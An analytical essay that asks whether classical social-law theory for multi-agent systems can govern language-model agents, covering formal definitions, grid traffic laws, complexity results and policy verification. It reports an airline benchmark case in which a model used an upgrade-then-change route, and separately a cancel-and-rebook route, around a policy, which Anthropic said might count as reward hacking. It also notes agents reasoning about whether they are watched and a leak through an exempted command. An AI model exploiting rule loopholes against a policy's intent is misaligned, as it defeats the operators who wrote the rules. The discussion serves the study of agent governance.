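# Can Design-Time Social Laws Govern Open-Ended Language-Model Agents?

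## What a social law is, and what a language-model agent is

In multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies programs or robots sharing an environment, a social law is a set of restrictions on what the agents may do. A designer fixes the law before the agents run, and it applies to all of them. A common simple example is a traffic rule for robots that travel through a building along marked paths. If every robot keeps to the right, no two will collide head-on, and they don't need a central controller or a negotiation each time they meet.

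The example comes from Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, one of the papers that founded the theory. The rule forbids any route that involves driving on the left, but in return each robot can rely on all the others to follow it. In *Artificial Social Systems*, Moses and Tennenholtz describe the general idea as letting agents act individually while restricting their actions so that their behaviour is compatible. Their example is a group of agents who want to fill a glass at a shared sink. Without a rule, a slow or weak agent may go thirsty. A rule that everyone must queue stops agents from pushing in and guarantees that anyone who wants water eventually gets some.

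Shoham and Tennenholtz arrived at social laws by rejecting two extremes. One is to have a single programmer write every robot's behaviour and work out all the interactions in advance. The Gofer project gave them reason to doubt this approach. It aimed to put a hundred or so mobile robots into a planned building at Stanford, where members of the department would program them individually, the way they already used their workstations. Nobody would control all the robots, and nobody would want to reprogram the whole population whenever one joined or left. The other extreme is to impose nothing in advance and let the robots resolve conflicts as they arise, by appealing to a supervisor or bargaining with one another. But there may then be so many conflicts that appeals overwhelm the supervisor, or the robots end up negotiating at every step.

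Shoham and Tennenholtz treat both extremes as degenerate social laws, since the first dictates every move and the second contains no rules. They wanted a law between the two, loose enough for each agent to reach its own goals but tight enough to stop it from wrecking the goals of others. Moses and Tennenholtz call the search for that balance the golden mean problem, and both papers formalize it and prove theorems about it. Both pairs of researchers thought good laws would reduce the need for supervisors and negotiation but not eliminate it.

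These robots could move from place to place, identify and grasp simple objects, follow a moving object, and do little else. A designer could list everything such a robot might do and forbid the actions that would cause trouble. Researchers are still developing the theory. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026) extends it to settings where an action's outcome depends partly on chance.

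### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, commonly called the harness, gives it tools and runs it in a loop towards a goal. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses this term and describes the combination as models that reason plus tools that act. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the simple loop behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives much the same account for agents built on its Claude models.

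For example, an office manager types, "Send a reminder to every customer whose invoice is more than sixty days overdue." The harness combines this goal with standing instructions and a description of each available tool, and passes the combined text, called the prompt, to the model. The model outputs either a final reply or a request to use a tool, called a tool call. Here it first requests a search of the accounts. The harness runs the search, which finds eleven overdue invoices, three of them with no email address on file, and adds the result to the prompt. It then runs the model again on the longer prompt. This time the model outputs a short script that searches old correspondence for the three missing addresses. The harness runs the script, adds what it found to the prompt, and runs the model once more. The model then makes eleven calls to the email tool. The loop stops when the model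 produces a message with no tool call, in this case a note telling the manager that the reminders have gone out.

Runs can be longer than that. Anthropic notes that a complex task can chain dozens of tool calls, and Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds before returning control to the user.

The manager in the example did not ask for a search of old correspondence, and no engineer had put "recover missing addresses from past emails" on a list of actions. The model wrote the script for that step because the previous result made it useful. This is the first big difference from a robot of the 1990s. Codex has a tool that accepts operating-system commands written by the model, and Anthropic's toolkit has an equivalent. One tool therefore covers an enormous range of acts. Bolin points out that the list of tools can also change in the middle of a conversation, because tool servers using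 MCP, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, can alter what they offer. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025), a classical agent selects a ready-made plan containing a known operation, whereas a language-model agent infers from a tool's description that it needs the tool and constructs the call on the spot. The paper describes this as a gain in flexibility and a loss in predictability, which seems right.

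A language-model agent also takes its instructions in prose. In older systems, a norm might be a logical formula, such as one requiring an agent that enters the park to pay the fee, and the agent's reasoning program could process the formula directly. Now the designer writes something like "always respect user privacy" into the standing instructions. Bădică and colleagues regard such sentences as social laws in effect, but they add that it is practically impossible to know what "privacy" or "harm" means inside the model. Two people may disagree about whether searching old correspondence for an address respects user privacy, and nobody can look up how the model interprets the instruction.

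An operator can also replace the model while keeping the tools and instructions, because the harness and the model are separate parts. Bolin treats a change of model halfway through a conversation as routine, and mentions it mainly because it slows the processing of the next request. The change matters more to a rule-maker, because an office agent can become much more capable overnight while its rules stay the same, whereas a robot that cannot open doors will remain unable to until somebody rebuilds it.

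### When a rule is written, and how it binds

People who discuss rules for agents often confuse the question of when someone writes a rule with the question of what makes an agent's conduct conform to it.

Moses and Tennenholtz treat writing a social law as chiefly an off-line activity, which designers do before the agents start. This period is called design time, and the period when the agents act is called run time. They favour design time because designers usually have more computing power and more patience than an agent that must act now, and because a good law prevents many conflicts. Designers can also change the surroundings to make the law easier to write, for example by adding traffic lights. Some rules are still made at run time. Two robots make a small rule when they agree on the spot which of them will move aside, and so does a manager who interrupts an agent to say that one particular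 customer should get a phone call.

The second, separate question is how to ensure that agents comply with the designer's norms. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre address it in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, taking the norms themselves as given. There are three broad ways to ensure compliance.

Prevention, which the technical literature calls regimentation, makes the forbidden act impossible. In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues give the example of a railway station with gates that keep passengers without tickets off the platform. A developer who uses Anthropic's toolkit can do the same to an agent by putting a tool on a blocked list. If the model requests that tool, the harness does not run it and returns a rejection message. According to Anthropic, the model then typically tries another approach or reports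 that it could not proceed.

A sanction leaves the act possible but penalizes it. If the station gates were removed, the system could fine anyone it found on the platform without a ticket. Dastani and colleagues stress that this works only if the system can observe the violation. Ye and Steinhardt (2026) built a version for language-model agents in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*. In one of their simulations, agents market products on a social media platform under written rules against deceptive claims and the like, and they can report one another. In the simplest arrangement, a single report, true or false, removes the accused agent, which earns nothing from then on.

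Under voluntary compliance, no barrier or penalty enforces the rule, which holds because the agent chooses to follow it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė et al., 2026) describes an email agent that negotiates a deal for its employer and is instructed never to disclose the private content of the messages it handles. To do its job, the agent needs both those messages and the ability to send email. If the instruction is the only safeguard, the private content is protected only if the agent follows it. The paper also observes that an employer can take away an employee's access to a file but not her ability to tell people what she knows.

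Which of the three is available depends a good deal on where the act takes place. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, give the example of a bank. The bank's computers can set up a barrier that makes it impossible to overdraw an account. They cannot stop the customer from writing a cheque for more than the account contains, because that happens on paper, outside the system. A rule against writing such cheques therefore has to rely on penalties or on the customer's good conduct.

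A rule set at design time can rely on either voluntary compliance or prevention. Suppose a firm decides, before it switches on any agent, that customer data must not leave the company. It can write this into the prompt and rely on the agent to comply. Or it can configure the mail server to reject outside addresses, which prevents the agent from emailing the data out but is a cruder rule, because it also blocks harmless messages. Both are design-time rules, even though the server checks each message at run time. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) makes a related distinction for agents that run buildings. Training shapes what an agent is disposed to do, while a check placed between its decision and the heating system determines what it may do. A command that fails the check does not execute, whatever the agent's disposition.

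The classical social law fits this scheme a little awkwardly. It relies on compliance, but by the programmer rather than the robot. It is not prevention, because a robot that must keep right is still physically able to drive on the left, and Moses and Tennenholtz distinguish what an agent can do from what the law allows it to do. They also attach no fines to the law. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's account, each programmer obeys the law and assumes that the others do too. Once the programmer has omitted left-hand routes from the robot's planning program, the robot doesn't have to decide whether to comply. With a language-model agent, compliance remains uncertain for as long as the agent runs, because the model produces each new action from a prompt in which the law is one passage among many.

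Specialists have known about this gap from the beginning. Shoham and Tennenholtz ended their paper by leaving to later work the question of how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents. Three decades later, *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still lists unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of the field and says it urgently needs to be relaxed. Some researchers would not even want perfect obedience. In *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues hold that an intelligent agent should be able to break a norm on purpose, and they include justified exceptions as one form of such disobedience.

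Social laws were meant to let a designer write the rules once, leave many independently built agents to pursue their own goals, and know that the agents would not obstruct one another. How much of this can a designer still guarantee when the agents are language models working in a loop?

Social laws are difficult to apply to language-model agents for three reasons. First, a social law forbids some actions from a list of possible ones. Even *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) begins by giving each agent a finite set of actions, but an agent that writes its own commands has no such list. Second, every law requires certain abilities of those who must follow it. Shoham and Tennenholtz note that a rule against littering depends on people being able to recognise garbage, and nobody has fully measured the abilities of a current language model. Third, an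 agent that can reason about a rule can also reason about whether anyone is checking, much like the drivers Baum and colleagues describe, who slow down before a speed camera and speed up after it.

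## What the classical guarantee promises and what it assumes

The classical guarantee is that if every agent obeys the law, each one can get from any state on a chosen list to any other state on that list, whatever the others decide to do. An agent's programmer doesn't need to know the other agents' goals or plans. Shoham and Tennenholtz stated this guarantee mathematically, and nearly every symbol in their statement stands for something the designer must know before any agent runs.

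### A law as a set of pairs

The model begins with a set of states, S, and a set of actions, A. A state describes an agent's situation at one moment, such as waiting at a certain junction and facing north. At each tick, all the agents act at the same time, each taking one action and moving to a new state. The model also includes a formal language for describing states. A sentence in this language, written φ (phi), is true in some states and false in others, as with "There is a robot on my right."

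A constraint is a pair (a, φ), where a is an action and φ is the condition under which the law forbids it. The pair (enter the junction, there is a robot on my right) forbids an agent from entering when a robot is on its right and allows it to enter otherwise. A social law is a set of such pairs, with at most one pair for each action. An agent may take any action that the law doesn't mention.

The result of an action is hard to specify because it depends on what everybody else does at the same moment. A car that turns left at a junction may complete the turn or hit another car. One could specify the position and movement of every other car and work out the exact result, or ignore the other cars and record both outcomes as possible. Shoham and Tennenholtz take a middle course by making the possible outcomes depend partly on the social law. Their transition function T takes a state s, an action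 a and a social law sl, and returns the set of states the agent may be in next. For a left turn, this set contains both the completed turn and the collision when there are no traffic rules, but only the completed turn when there are good ones.

T must meet two conditions. First, if the law forbids action a in state s, then T(s, a, sl) is the empty set, so a forbidden action has no outcome in the model. Second, every outcome possible under a stricter law must also be possible under a looser one. A stricter law therefore leaves the agent with fewer actions, but their outcomes are at least as predictable.

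A legal plan assigns to every state one action that the law permits there. An execution of the plan is any sequence of states that could result from following it. A plan can have many executions because T often allows several next states after the planned action.

The last ingredient is a set F of focal states, the states agents may need to travel between. A law is useful if, for any two focal states s₁ and s₂, there is a legal plan such that every execution of it starting in s₁ passes through s₂. The plan must therefore work without luck, even if other agents use any means the law permits to obstruct it. The guarantee does assume that those agents obey the law.

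A law can prevent every accident and still fail this test. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, give the example of a law that lets a car enter a junction only if the crossing road is free. No cars collide, but two cars that arrive together on crossing roads may wait for each other for ever. Giving one of the roads right of way solves the problem. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, make the two halves of usefulness explicit. Safety goals, such as avoiding collisions, must hold at all times. Liveness goals, such as reaching a certain place, are ones that each agent must be able to achieve if it wants to. (Their paper is mainly about minimal laws, which restrict agents no more than these goals require.)

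*A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* defines a law as useful if no prohibited outcome can occur when everyone obeys it, so a law that bans every action qualifies. That law would not be useful under the 1995 definition, because no agent could go anywhere.

### Robots on a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz try out the idea on a grid of n by n cells, which might represent the aisles of a warehouse. At each step, a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell. Robots collide if they are in the same cell. They receive destinations at random times, and any cell may be a destination.

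Traffic Law 1 is for robots that cannot sense one another. It sends them all round one fixed circuit. The circuit runs up the right-hand edge, left along the top row, then back and forth down through the remaining rows to the bottom right corner. It closes only if n is even, which the law assumes. Robots that start in different cells and advance one cell per step always keep the same distance apart along the circuit, so they never collide. Each robot also eventually reaches its destination, because the circuit passes through every cell.

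The law is useful but very inefficient, and it leaves a robot's programmer nothing to plan. On a 10 by 10 grid, the circuit has 100 cells and a robot may not turn round, so it must travel 99 steps to reach the cell directly behind it.

Under Traffic Law 5, the robots are still blind but have some choice of route. Each robot travels from a point beside the bottom right corner to the top left corner by any shortest path, moving only up or left, and stays out of the top row until it reaches that corner. It then returns along the top row, which the law keeps clear of outbound robots, and down the right-hand edge. Two outbound robots that set out at different times are always at different distances from the starting point, so they can never be in the same cell, whichever paths they choose. Shoham and Tennenholtz show that a robot can reach any destination within 4n steps (40 on the 10 by 10 grid)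 as long as there are fewer than n robots. However, a robot with several destinations may need more than one trip to visit them all.

Traffic Law 2 gives the robots much more freedom, but it requires them to detect other robots one cell away. It covers the grid with a network of one-way roads. Horizontal roads alternate between right and left, vertical roads alternate between down and up, and the robot that reaches a junction first goes first. The blocks between the roads measure 2m by 2m cells, where m is the number of robots. A robot drives to the block that contains its destination, making at most a small fixed number of turns, and enters at a set point. It waits there for a prescribed period and then crosses the block in exactly 4m − 2 steps, passing through its destination on the way. Robots inside a block stay clear of one another because, as under Traffic Law 5, the one that entered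 earlier is always further along.

Suppose a robot alone on the grid could reach its destination in t steps. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that under Traffic Law 2 it has a plan that takes t + 2n + o(n) steps, if the number of robots grows no faster than the square root of n. The 2n comes from the waiting period, and o(n) is a remainder that becomes negligible relative to n as the grid grows. A trip that would take n steps on an empty grid therefore takes about 3n steps under the law.

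On a small grid, such as 10 by 10, the remainder could be larger than the rest of the formula, so the formula is meant for large grids. On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells with about thirty robots, a robot heading for a neighbouring cell may need 999,999 steps under Traffic Law 1, against roughly 2,000 plus the remainder under Traffic Law 2. The energy saving is even greater, because a waiting robot can switch itself off. On long trips, a robot uses hardly more energy than it would if it were alone on the grid.

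Traffic Law 2 gives robots more freedom than Traffic Law 1, because a robot with several errands can choose their order by criteria that the law's designer never knew about. But Traffic Law 1 is simpler. It fits in a few sentences and works for blind robots, while Traffic Law 2 has eight clauses, one of which Shoham and Tennenholtz concede looks strange, and fails if the robots' sensors fail.

### How hard it is to find a useful law

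Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these laws by hand. They also asked whether a computer could take a description of the agents and the focal states and return a useful law, or report that none exists. They prove that this problem is NP-complete in n, where n is now the number of states rather than the side of a grid. A computer can check a proposed law fairly quickly, but in the worst cases, the running time of every known method for finding one grows extremely fast with n.

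The proof shows where the difficulty lies. It starts from a standard logic puzzle in which each letter must be set to true or false so that every statement in a list, such as "x or y or not-z", is true. Shoham and Tennenholtz turn each statement into a step the agent must take to reach its goal, and each option in the statement into an action. The action for x moves the agent forward only if the law forbids the action for not-x, and vice versa, so no law works if one step can be passed only with x and another only with not-x. Finding a useful law therefore amounts to solving the puzzle. A ban that helps an agent in one place may remove an action it needs elsewhere, and the designer has to reconcile all these demands at once.

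They then look for special cases that are easier. Limiting how many transitions are possible from each state, to a number that grows like the logarithm of n, doesn't help by itself. The problem becomes polynomial, meaning that the running time grows only as a fixed power of n, if three further conditions hold:

1. The number of focal states stays below a fixed constant.
2. Between any two focal states there is a legal plan that always passes through the same sequence of states, so that nothing other agents do can alter the route.
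3. Between any two focal states there is a legal plan of at most about log n / log log n steps.

Dropping any one of these conditions without adding another makes the problem NP-complete again. The limit in the third condition comes from counting paths. With about log n choices at each of log n / log log n steps, the number of possible paths is (log n) raised to the power (log n / log log n), which equals n, and a computer can search that many one by one. For a billion states, however, the limit allows only about six steps, up to a constant factor.

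Another tractable case involves agents called modular agents. A robot's state usually consists of components, such as its location, its orientation and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect any one component. Traffic rules affect whether the robot can move down a corridor, for example, but rules about closing windows or taking the last cookie do not. A computer can find a useful law in polynomial time if the number of components grows like log n, each component has a fixed number of settings, and only a fixed number of laws affect each component.

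This sounds better than it is, because n is the number of states, which doubles with each additional yes-or-no component. Thirty such components give 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n can therefore take time exponential in the number of components, which is the more natural measure of the agent's complexity.

Later researchers have built working tools despite this. Karpas and colleagues check a given law automatically by looking for ways it could fail. Their method gives each agent a private copy of the world and adds a shared one. An ordinary planning program then searches for a set of plans that each succeed in private but fail when the agents carry them out together. If no such set exists, the agents can safely plan alone.

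Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas (2020), in *Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS*, used this check to search for laws automatically. Their program starts with no restrictions, forbids one action at a time and runs the check after each change. With |A| actions there are 2^|A| candidate laws, too many to try them all. But each failed check produces a set of clashing plans, and any law that works must forbid at least one action in that set. In their illustration, this cuts the options at one step from 800 to 30. They tested eight versions of the search on 91 benchmark problems. Together, the versions settled 22, finding a law for 18 and proving that none exists for the other four.

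More expressive laws are not necessarily harder to find. The 1995 model pairs actions with conditions on the current state. *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2024) also allows conditions on what groups of agents could bring about, and finding a law remains NP-complete. For some other variants of the problem, *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* reports difficulty beyond EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

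These results limit automatic law-making more than they limit social laws. A designer does the difficult computation only once, before the agents start, and can often avoid it. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that one can show that keeping to the right is a good rule without simulating every route a driver might plan. A useful law carries the same guarantee however it was found. The assumptions behind the guarantee are a bigger concern because they apply to every law, including those designed by hand.

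### When outcomes depend partly on chance

Under the 1995 definition, a law is useful only if an agent is certain to reach its goal state. This is too strict for robots whose wheels sometimes slip. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* replaces the yes-or-no test with a number, α (alpha), between 0 and 1. It also replaces goal states with rewards, which each agent collects over time and tries to maximize.

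The definition compares the reward an agent could expect alone with the reward it can expect when the others act too. Each agent has a default behaviour, usually to do nothing. Agent i assumes that all the others follow their defaults and finds its best policy under that assumption. Eᵢ is the reward it would then expect, with later rewards discounted. Now suppose that every agent plans this way and they all act together in the real environment. The environment is α-robust if every agent i can still expect a reward of at least α × Eᵢ, whichever of their best policies the agents pick. A social law changes the environment by restricting the agents, and a good law raises α without lowering Eᵢ too much.

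The paper's smallest example has two agents on a two-by-two grid. Blue starts in the north-west corner and earns 1 for reaching the south-east. Red starts in the south-east and earns 1 for reaching the north-west. If they ever occupy the same cell, both are stuck there and earn nothing. If each plans as if the other were off the grid, and we ignore discounting, each expects to earn 1, so E is 1 for both. But each has two equally good routes, one through the north-east corner and one through the south-west. In two of the four combinations, they choose the same corner and collide. Neither agent is therefore guaranteed any reward, so α cannot be above zero.

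Under a law that allows only clockwise moves, Blue has to go through the north-east and Red through the south-west, so they never meet. E is still 1 and α rises to 1, so each agent can count on earning the full reward.

An agent can count on α × Eᵢ, and a restrictive law may raise one factor while lowering the other. If every car had to stay below ten miles an hour, α would be high, but Eᵢ would be low because nobody would get anywhere quickly. The paper tests this on longer grids where fast moves sometimes slip sideways and slow moves never do. Banning fast moves helps when two agents travel in opposite directions in neighbouring lanes, but makes no difference when they travel in the same direction. When the agents swap corners under the clockwise law, the ban helps on short grids and hurts on long ones.

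To compute α, a program first solves each agent's simplified problem and records every action that is optimal in each state. For each agent, it then finds the combination of recorded actions, chosen for all the agents including that one, that gives that agent the least reward. Dividing this reward by the agent's Eᵢ gives a ratio, and α is the lowest ratio among all the agents. The method needs a complete model of the environment, including the probability of every outcome. It also needs each agent's optimal value function, which gives the best total reward the agent could expect from each state, or close bounds on that function.

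α-robustness is a weaker guarantee than a useful law in the 1995 sense. A useful law protects an agent from anything the others may lawfully do, whereas α-robustness protects it only if the others follow policies that are optimal for themselves. A robot that obeys every rule but wanders aimlessly or plans badly can therefore break the α-robustness guarantee without breaking the older one. As a remedy, the paper suggests letting the malicious controller also use actions that fall short of optimal by a set margin.

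### What the designer has to know beforehand

The classical guarantee rests on six assumptions. The later work relaxes some of them a little, but mostly it inherits them.

The first assumption is that the designer can list the states. S is finite in the complexity results, and T must be defined for each state, action and law. This is reasonable for a grid, where a robot's state is little more than its position. Describing each state by a set of facts, as Nir and colleagues do, makes the list shorter to write down. But somebody still has to decide in advance which facts matter, and the resulting law does not depend on any others.

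Shoham and Tennenholtz also assume that the designer knows every action the agents can take, and that all the agents have the same hardware and so the same actions. They regard the shared hardware as a convenience and don't think their results depend on it. The known set of actions is harder to do without, because a law consists of actions paired with conditions and cannot forbid an action that nobody has named.

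In *I Would If I Could*, Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann (2026) observe that researchers still rarely model agents whose available actions change. They offer a logic in which a designer can grant or revoke actions while the system runs. In their example, two household robots look after an elderly man. His medicine drawer sticks, and the robot assigned to open it cannot do so alone, so the designer grants the drawer-opening action to the other robot as well. But the model already contains this action and its effect in every state before the designer grants it, so an agent can gain only abilities that the designer has already described.

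The guarantee also assumes that each agent can tell whether a law's condition holds. A robot that cannot see to its right cannot follow a rule about robots on its right, so Traffic Law 2 comes with a requirement about sensors. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz acknowledge that a sensor may fail, or that an agent may have no access to the state it is supposed to check, but they leave the problem to later work. In either case, the agent may break the law without meaning to, and the guarantee no longer holds. Karpas and colleagues apply the same principle to waiting. Telling a robot to wait for something makes sense only if the robot can sense when it has happened.

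The designer only has to know the full set of goals an agent might have, not which one it will have on a given day. On the grid this is trivial, since any cell may be a destination. But in general, a useful law guarantees nothing about states outside F. If an agent acquires an unforeseen goal, the law may block every route to it, even if no one has made a mistake by the theory's standards. Computing α requires more, namely every agent's full reward function.

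The guarantee holds only if every agent obeys the law. Because T returns the empty set for a forbidden action, the theory doesn't define what happens after a violation. Under Traffic Law 1, a single robot that stops without permission can cause a collision, because the robot behind it is blind and the law requires it to keep moving. Later papers often build obedience into the model in a similar way. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* describes a mechanism that pays agents to accept restrictions, but it still implements a law by deleting the forbidden actions from the model.

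Karpas and colleagues define a law as adversarially robust if an agent can still reach its goal when all the others care only about stopping it but use only the actions the law allows. Here too, the guarantee assumes obedience but not goodwill. In any real system, that assumption may fail because an agent willing to sabotage others may also be willing to break the law.

Finally, the guarantee assumes that the population stays roughly as the designer expected. Under Traffic Law 1, robots can easily come and go, since a new one can join the circuit at any free cell. Traffic Law 2 is less flexible because its block size and waiting period both depend on m. The designer has to set a maximum number of robots, and exceeding it may mean redrawing the roads. Adding a robot with different abilities is a bigger problem than exceeding the maximum, since that robot may do things that T doesn't describe.

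Shoham and Tennenholtz acknowledge these limits. At the end of the paper, they raise the question of "rogue agents" and class obedience among the harder assumptions to relax. They also concede that a designer cannot always compute a law off-line, because the designer may not know "the makeup of the agents" beforehand, or that makeup may later change. They ask whether the agents could then converge on a law by trial and error while they run.

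## Actions that cannot be listed in advance

To prove that a social law is useful, a designer has to know what the agents can do. This is hard with language-model agents, and the usual explanation is that their actions are "open-ended", a term with several meanings. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (Chen, Badshah and colleagues, 2025) uses it for simulated societies in which agents and their environment keep changing each other. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls an agent's action space open because the agent combines tools as it runs, visits arbitrary web addresses and produces sequences of operations with no fixed limit. Only some kinds of open-endedness undermine the classical guarantee.

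### Four meanings of "open-ended"

The set of actions may be too large to list. A standard keyboard produces 95 printable characters, counting the space, so there are 95¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁹⁸, possible commands of exactly 100 characters. Most are gibberish, but no computer could check them all to find the ones that aren't.

The set may also be infinite if commands can have any length. A real computer's memory limits their length, so in practice an infinite set differs little from a very large one.

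The action vocabulary may also grow. An agent that could search the accounts and send email on Monday may be able to issue refunds on Tuesday because somebody has connected a new tool.

Finally, it may be impossible to tell what an action will do from its form. The command "run cleanup.py" looks the same whether the script deletes temporary files or the customer database, and the agent may have written the script just before running it.

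The number of actions alone is not a problem, because one condition can cover any number of them. Suppose a company forbids its agents to email anyone outside the company. There are infinitely many forbidden emails, but a program can recognise each one from the characters after the @ sign. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases. Shoham and Tennenholtz used a single argument to show that Traffic Law 1, the fixed circuit for blind robots, works on every grid with an even side.

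A growing set of actions causes problems for a design-time law. In the 1995 model, an agent may take any action that the law doesn't mention, so a new tool is lawful as soon as someone connects it. A designer can instead forbid everything the law doesn't mention, but must then review each new tool before agents can use it, including how it combines with existing permissions. Suppose an office agent may read the payroll file but has no way to send anything out of the company. If someone adds a tool that publishes web pages, the unchanged permission to read the file becomes dangerous because the agent could publish what it reads.

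Agents' action vocabularies are growing quickly. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available tools created for the MCP standard between November 2024 and February 2026. AI coding agents helped write 6% of the new tool servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. Stein warns that if agents build tools for other agents, the number of tools may grow beyond what humans can oversee.

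The problem is worse when the designer cannot tell what effects an action will have. In the classical transition function, the designer would have to list almost every possible state of the computer as a result of "run this script". Rules about the form of a command are then a poor way to control its effects. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a coding agent that had to ask for approval before running many of the commands that could send data to unknown places. Its developers had exempted a routine command for testing network connections, but that command also sends a query to an outside server, which was enough to leak secrets.

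### The argument from enumeration

These difficulties suggest a general argument against applying the classical guarantee to language-model agents:

1. The guarantee covers every state the agents may get into and every action the law permits there.
2. A designer can establish it only by checking the cases one by one, or by reasoning from a description that covers them all.
3. The actions of language-model agents allow neither.
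4. Therefore, no designer can establish the guarantee for these agents.

The first premise follows from the definition of a useful law. A designer could accept a weaker standard, such as agents reaching their goals in 99 of 100 test runs. That result would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't rule out a conflict that never came up in the tests.

It also seems right that a designer needs either a list or a description, although a description can do more than one might expect. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes out its plan as a graph of tool calls and conditions, and a program verifies the plan before the agent calls any tool. In one example, the plan looks up a flight booking, works out how long ago the customer made it, and cancels it if that was within 24 hours. The airline's policy also requires a check that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip.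 The plan omits this check, so the verifier rejects it. At each point in the plan, the verifier keeps a formula for what must be true there, such as "the customer booked at most 24 hours ago". This one formula covers every booking that fits it, so the verifier doesn't need to try out bookings individually.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a description for much messier situations. The system reduces each requested action and its context to a fixed set of records, each with a limited number of possible values. One record, for example, gives the origin of a piece of information in the request, such as the user or an untrusted web page. Before deployment, a solver searches all combinations of values for any that the rules would allow but a safety requirement forbids. If it finds none, the rules are sound for every situation the records can describe. But a language model fills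 in some of the records. If it wrongly records that an attacker's address came from the user, the agent may still send data to the attacker, even though the proof remains valid.

The third premise, that designers can neither list nor describe a language-model agent's actions in advance, is the weakest. They cannot list the actions of an agent that writes its own commands. But if each of the agent's tools does one well-specified thing, they can describe the tools' effects, and the premise is false. It is close to true for an agent with a tool that runs arbitrary scripts.

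Even then, a designer can limit what scripts do without knowing their contents. For example, a script on a computer with no network connection can't email anyone. Such limits can ensure that certain bad things never happen, but they help much less with attainability, the requirement that every agent can still reach its goals. If two agents share a folder, either one's script might rename files the other needs, and cutting off the network wouldn't prevent that.

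The argument therefore holds for agents with general tools that act on shared resources, but not for all language-model agents. Even where it holds, a law may still work well, though nobody can prove that it will.

### An upgrade that unlocked a forbidden change

A complete list of actions doesn't guarantee a good law either, because permitted steps can add up to a result the designer wanted to prevent. A well-documented case comes from τ²-bench ("tau-squared bench"), a set of simulated customer-service tasks from the company Sierra. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version. In its airline tasks, the agent has six tools that change the booking database and seven that do not. The database part of this environment is as predictable as a robot's grid, because the same call in the same state always has the same result.

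The agent also receives a written policy. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) quotes the two relevant clauses: "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" and "All reservations, including basic economy, can change cabin without changing the flights."

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* described how the new model applied these clauses. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later, and the benchmark's expected response was a refusal. In its written reasoning, the model worked out that although it could not change the flights on a basic economy ticket, it could upgrade the ticket to economy or business and then change the flights, which the policy allows for those tickets. The customer would have to pay more. The benchmark scored this solution as a failure. Anthropic called it insightful and legitimate, but added that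 similar behaviour elsewhere might count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or objective in an unintended way.

Anthropic is more critical in its system card, a technical report on the same model, where it describes the upgrade as a loophole leading to an outcome that "the policy was designed to prevent". The model also found a second loophole, which was to cancel a booking and make a new one for the desired dates, on the grounds that this was not a modification. Nobody had told it to look for loopholes. Anthropic thinks empathy drove the behaviour, and quotes the model's remark "This is heartbreaking" about a customer who had to rebook after a death in the family.

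The model did not break the letter of the two clauses. Cao points out that "without changing the flights" could be a strict condition on cabin changes or just an observation about them. The two-step route satisfies even the strict reading, since the first call changes only the cabin and the second applies to a ticket that is no longer basic economy. Another part of the policy offers a better argument for a violation, though it still seems weak. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) reprints a τ-bench version of the policy that says an agent should not offer "procedures not provided by the user or available tools", and this customer had asked for a new date rather than an upgrade. But the policy itself mentions cabin changes, and the agent has a tool for making them.

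There is also a good case that the model used the rule correctly, because a real airline sells much the same thing. According to United Airlines' *Basic Economy* page, passengers can add the option to change or cancel their flight. Luthi and Harrington, in *How to Add United Economy Benefits to a Basic Economy Ticket*, give a starting price of $74.50 each way on domestic routes. Yao and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with an agent that refuses to change a basic economy flight but, because the customer bought the ticket less than 24 hours earlier, offers to cancel it and book another. If the rule exists to make people pay for flexibility, a customer who upgrades has paid for it. This defence doesn't cover a variant in the system card, in which the agent downgrades the ticket again after changing the flights, because the passenger pays nothing for the flexibility if the airline refunds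 the difference.

On balance, the rule was badly written, because its text doesn't settle what the agent should do. Cao examined two tasks that depend on these clauses. The benchmark's answer key accepts the upgrade route in one and requires a refusal in the other. Cao ran three models four times each on the task where the upgrade was correct, and only one of the twelve runs earned credit, though some of the others failed for unrelated reasons. GPT-5 read the policy as lifting the restriction after an upgrade, but Kimi-K2-Thinking read it as keeping the restriction in place. Sierra later revised both tasks but left the policy unchanged. One customer now asks for the upgrade and the other refuses to consider it, so the correct answers are still opposite.

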